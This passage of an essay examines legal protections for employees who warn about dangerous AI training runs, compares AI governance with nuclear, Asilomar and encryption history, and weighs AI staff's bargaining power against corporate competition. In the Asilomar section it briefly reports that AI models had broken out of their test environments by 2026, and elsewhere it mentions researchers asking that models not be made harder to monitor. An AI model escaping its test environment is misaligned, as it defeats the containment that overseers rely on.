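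| SB 53 | A superior, a covered colleague with power to investigate, the attorney general or a federal authority | Only if managing such risks is part of her job and she has reasonable cause to expect harm above the threshold |
| New York's law, if she worked there | Usually her employer first, then a public body | Likely, if the danger is substantial and specific |
| EU rules, if she worked there | The company, a national authority or the AI Office; the public in some cases | Yes, if she reasonably believes the company is neglecting its duty to reduce systemic risks |
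| The proposed federal act | A superior, a regulator, law enforcement or Congress | Yes, if she reasonably believes the company has failed to respond appropriately to a substantial and specific danger |
| Section 211, if she worked at a reactor | Her employer, the NRC or Congress | Yes, if she reasonably believes the plant is breaking nuclear safety law |

SB 53 may not cover a researcher whose job is to make a training run work. Her safest course is probably to persuade a colleague on the safety team to make a protected report. Even if that colleague went to the attorney general, the run would probably continue. The Institute for Law & AI points out that the attorney general has no clear mandate to intervene when a company has broken no law, and that no federal agency has established authority over such risks. The European AI Office, by contrast, can fine a developer and require it to reduce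 a serious risk.

She could also lose money that a court might not restore. Suppose she earns $400,000 a year and is waiting to receive shares worth $5 million. If the company fired her and she won under the federal bill two years later, double back pay would come to $1.6 million plus interest. She might not get the shares, because courts have not settled how to treat shares an employee has yet to earn. If she were on a work visa, she might have to leave the country long before the case ended.

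None of the American laws in the table would clearly protect her if she gave the company's test results to a journalist. She could resign and say publicly that she thought the run was too dangerous, as long as she revealed nothing confidential, but she would normally forfeit the unearned shares.

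## Which lessons from the older cases carry over to AI?

American law would do little for that engineer, and people who want more restraint in AI often look to older fields for models, many of them to nuclear history. An interviewer once asked Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, whether he worried about ending up like Robert Oppenheimer. Hassabis answered by recommending an international institution for AI, like the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites to check that governments are not diverting material to weapons. The AI Frontiers essay *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (2025) recounts this exchange and calls the comparison a mistake.

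### Does the nuclear comparison mislead?

The essay gives three reasons. AI is useful in almost every industry, whereas nuclear technology matters to world politics mainly as a weapon. A bomb also needs plutonium or enriched uranium, and the countries that have these materials can refuse to sell them. Advanced chips are the nearest equivalent in AI, and one Taiwanese company makes most of them, but smugglers have reportedly taken many to China, and people can easily copy a trained model. Finally, even one crude bomb transforms a country's position, while a slightly better model is usually only slightly more useful. The essay acknowledges that superintelligence might be an exception. That is a large exception, because superintelligence is what many people calling for a slowdown fear.

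*Today's AI Threat*, from the Stanford security research center CISAC, uses a different nuclear comparison. It compares AI to nuclear winter, the global cooling that might follow a nuclear war, because both could disrupt many connected systems in ways that are hard to predict.

Some accounts of the older cases are wrong. *Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (2026) cites the 1975 Asilomar conference and the bird flu dispute as precedents for restricting what scientists publish. But the Asilomar rules restricted experiments, and the journals published both flu papers.

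Hatz, who reviewed 43 works that apply nuclear history to AI, replies that most uses of that history don't require the two technologies to be very similar. Nuclear history supplies concepts such as deterrence. It also widens the range of options people will discuss, since in 1946 governments seriously considered giving an international body a monopoly on dangerous nuclear work. And it offers warnings. Ord, for example, argues that an AI developer can't count on secrecy to keep its lead, because Soviet spies got the bomb's secrets despite the security at Los Alamos. Rivals would stay close behind, leaving little time for any safety research the developer had put off until the end.

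This reply is partly right, but Ord's warning does depend on some similarity between AI and the bomb, because it assumes that AI secrets leak about as easily as bomb secrets did. The comparison was also likely to look useful in the review, because the review excluded works that discussed the analogy without studying a nuclear case closely. Hatz acknowledges that history happened only once, so nobody can check what a different decision would have changed.

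However, the critics mostly object to copying nuclear treaties, and their objections apply less to lessons about dissent. An engineer's decision to warn her boss depends on her pay, friendships and fears, whether she works on nuclear technology or AI.

In *Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance*, Vermeer (2024) suggests that nuclear controls would suit AI that is very dangerous and needs scarce equipment, while the rules for genetic engineering would suit AI that is dangerous but easy to obtain. Frontier AI could fit both descriptions, because training a model requires many expensive chips but a thief could copy the finished model cheaply.

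### The second Asilomar

In January 2017 about 150 people, including Hassabis and Elon Musk, met at the conference center where the biologists had gathered in 1975. (The figure comes from IIIM, an Icelandic research institute whose director attended.) The Future of Life Institute, which organized the 2023 pause letter, had collected proposals for governing AI. According to its *A Principled AI Discussion in Asilomar* (2017), small groups rewrote the proposals at the meeting, and the organizers kept the 23 that at least 90% of participants supported.

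The Future of Life Institute's *Asilomar AI Principles* (2017) says developers should "actively cooperate to avoid corner-cutting on safety standards." Another principle puts self-improving systems under "strict safety and control measures." But the document doesn't name any experiment that should stop or anyone to check compliance. Engineers therefore can't use it to decide whether to start a training run, whereas the 1975 statement specified which biology experiments needed an airlock.

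That vagueness probably helped produce the 90% support. Dan Weld, a computer scientist at the University of Washington, agreed that nobody should assume an upper limit on what AI could do, but added that "this principle bothers me." He thought it implied that superhuman AI was close, and he was much more worried about lost jobs and terrorists using AI.

Blue and Hogan argue that the organizers of the 2017 meeting copied the form of the 1975 meeting without the conditions that had made it work. Publicly funded scientists led the 1975 meeting. They had already halted the experiments in question, and they discussed laboratory hazards they understood. The 2017 meeting brought together wealthy people and companies with money at stake to discuss dangers that were still largely unknown. The Future of Life Institute did not call for a pause until 2023. Paul Berg had warned in 2008 that once corporate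 scientists dominated a field, "it will simply be too late" for his approach. The institute's defense, in its *Asilomar AI Principles*, is that meetings of experts from companies and universities improve everyone's understanding.

The point about timing is the most convincing. In 1975 the biologists needed to agree on rules before they could resume their experiments, while the AI researchers in 2017 could continue their work without agreeing on anything. The contrast over money is weaker, because Stanford applied for a patent on gene cloning. The complaint about unknown dangers has also become less convincing, since the hazards of 1975 were hypothetical too, and by the summer of 2026 AI models had broken out of their test environments.

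### What AI staff can bargain with

Belfield (2020), in *Activism by the AI Community*, offers two explanations for why AI researchers had won several disputes. One is that they formed an "epistemic community," a network of recognized experts who share beliefs and a policy aim. Nuclear strategists had formed one before the 1972 treaty limiting missile defenses. The other is that employers could not easily replace them. In 2018, for example, 50 researchers announced a boycott of KAIST, a South Korean university, over a suspected autonomous weapons project. The university soon said it would not work on such weapons.

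Belfield also treats decisions about military AI as requiring agreement among the government, a company's managers and its staff. He suggests that the government and managers had overlooked the staff until Google's employees rebelled over Project Maven. But he expected staff to lose some power if universities trained many more specialists, or if newcomers did not share the field's culture. Confidentiality agreements and the lack of unions already favored employers.

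Five years later, Abdalla (2025), in *$100,000 or the Robot Gets it! Tech Workers’ Resistance Guide*, found that successes had become rarer. He counted 153 actions by Google and Microsoft workers reported in American newspapers, including leaks, petitions and lawsuits. The number of actions peaked in the late 2010s and then declined. He reports that companies had begun to retaliate more and to sign contracts that did not let them cancel in response to staff pressure.

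His count depends on what editors chose to print, and the most common subject was working conditions rather than dangerous research. The activism has continued. *Tech Workers Are Fighting Against Silicon Valley’s AI Push* (Bansal, 2026) reports that Google DeepMind workers in Britain voted in May to unionize, hoping to stop the company from supplying AI to armed forces.

### Do pauses work when the forbidden step is clear?

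*Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) presents the rules that followed the biologists' 1974 moratorium as proof that risky research can continue under careful controls. But the He Jiankui case shows that a clear rule doesn't stop someone determined to break it in secret.

It is hard even to write a clear rule for AI, because developers often learn what a model can do only after they have trained it. Biologists sometimes have the same problem. The New Atlantis describes how two Australian researchers trying to make a contraceptive for mice accidentally produced a deadlier mousepox virus. To avoid this problem, California's SB 53 sets its threshold by the amount of computation used to train a model, which a company can estimate beforehand. But the amount needed for a given ability keeps falling. If better methods cut it by two-thirds each year, a model exactly at the threshold today would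 need only a ninth as much computation in two years, and would fall well below the threshold while being just as dangerous.

A narrower rule might work better. The researchers OpenAI dismissed asked companies not to make their models any harder to monitor. An engineer could often tell when a new training method would break that rule, though the rule wouldn't address many other dangers.

### Can a shared funder enforce restraint?

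The NIH's power over recombinant DNA research supports the idea that funders can restrain dangerous research, but the history of encryption shows that they may not if they don't share the worry. In the 1970s the National Security Agency, which intercepts foreign communications, feared that academic work on codes would make its job harder. Vermeer recounts that the agency tried and failed to get the National Science Foundation to stop funding this work.

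The security agency then agreed with academics on a limited form of review. That agreement broke down as banks and online shops came to need encryption and felt excluded from the decisions. The government restricted exports of strong encryption until about 2000, but determined foreign users got it anyway. The restrictions also encouraged companies to build weak versions for export, which contributed to flaws that researchers were still finding in 2023 in a radio standard for emergency services. People who want to restrict AI should take this case seriously, because the restrictions did lasting harm.

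Investors in AI companies could demand caution, but they invest to earn a return. Governments might instead control the supply of chips, as they have controlled the supply of uranium. Hatz cites an argument that inspectors could check compliance with an AI treaty about as well as they check compliance with nuclear ones if they focused on chips. Controlling chips could limit new training runs, but it would do little about a model that somebody had already stolen or released.

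### Should experts decide alone?

Experts' advice about dangerous research may reflect their own interests, even when they campaign for restraint. After the First World War, many American chemists argued that poison gas was the most humane weapon, and the American Chemical Society successfully lobbied against the treaty banning it. Matias (2026), in *Strange Stability*, discusses a book by the historian Benjamin Wilson, who found that Cold War experts gained money and power by advising the government while also promoting arms control. They favored developing weapons without deploying them, which kept their research funded. Some AI employees now make a similar proposal, to keep the best models inside the companies.

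The counterexamples are the laboratory rules of 1975, which the Cambridge residents' panel largely accepted, and the suspended tuberculosis projects of 2025, where it was politicians who misjudged. Experts seem better placed to decide how to contain a hazard than to decide how much danger others should accept.

It is harder to divide the decision this way with AI, because outsiders know about an unreleased model mainly what the company or its employees tell them. A biologist outside Berg's laboratory, by contrast, could understand his plan from a description. The public can't judge an unreleased model's dangers well or take much part in the decision unless the company's employees are free to talk.

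### Does punishing one dissenter silence many?

Abdalla's figures fit this lesson, since reported protests fell as retaliation increased, though he can't show that one caused the other. The American nuclear regulator's worry that its staff keep quiet because they believe there will be reprisals also fits.

Punishing a dissenter can provoke others to protest, as it did in the cases of Timnit Gebru and Oppenheimer. But signing a petition with hundreds of colleagues is much safer than sending a manager an unwelcome memo, so a company could face a noisy protest over a dismissal and still stop hearing about faults that only one or two people have noticed.

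### How AI companies differ from the older laboratories

| Difference | Effect on dissent | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Private ownership of the work | Weaker | The company controls the evidence, and a critic who publishes it can be sued |
| Investors and staff shares | Mostly weaker | Speaking up can cost an employee a fortune and annoy colleagues who own shares; giving up the shares does make a warning more believable |
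| Competition between companies and countries | Mostly weaker | Managers can say that a rival will do the work anyway, though the rival may also offer the objector a job |
| No clear definition of a dangerous training run | Weaker | An objector can't point to a line that the company has crossed |
| Scarce staff who can easily move | Stronger | The company loses skills that it can't quickly replace |

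Competition can lead a company to abandon a promise. According to an unsigned online essay, Futures Garden's *The AI Race*, Anthropic revised its safety policy early in 2026 and removed a commitment to pause if its safety measures fell behind. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, said unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead." Employees could no longer cite the commitment to argue for a pause.

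When developers compete, a dissenter's success can even create a new risk. Hatz describes a model of technology races in which spending on safety sometimes increases the danger because it encourages developers to release less mature systems sooner. A safety researcher who fixes one fault may therefore make managers confident enough to move faster.

The argument from foreign competition is harder for employees to answer, because they rarely see the intelligence needed to judge it. Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025) predicts that the race between the United States and China will intensify, and includes a paper by Sarah Kreps on how faster development could make relations between rival powers more stable. If a dangerous rival is close behind, slowing down could be a serious mistake. But people have been wrong about such races. In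 the late 1950s American analysts feared that the Soviet Union would soon have hundreds of long-range missiles. In 1961 American intelligence found four, when the United States had about forty. The new estimate was so secret that few of the people working to close the supposed gap could use it to object.

The one clear advantage AI staff have is that they are scarce, and this gives them more influence over some projects than others. A company gives in when refusing would hurt it more than agreeing. Google could drop one drone contract with little loss, but a company that delayed its next model might lose its lead, so the same number of resignations would achieve less. An engineer who moves to a competitor also speeds up the competitor's work.

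Belfield worried that universities would make AI researchers easier to replace. By 2026 companies were using AI to do a growing share of AI research. If that continues, managers will need fewer people's consent to start a training run.
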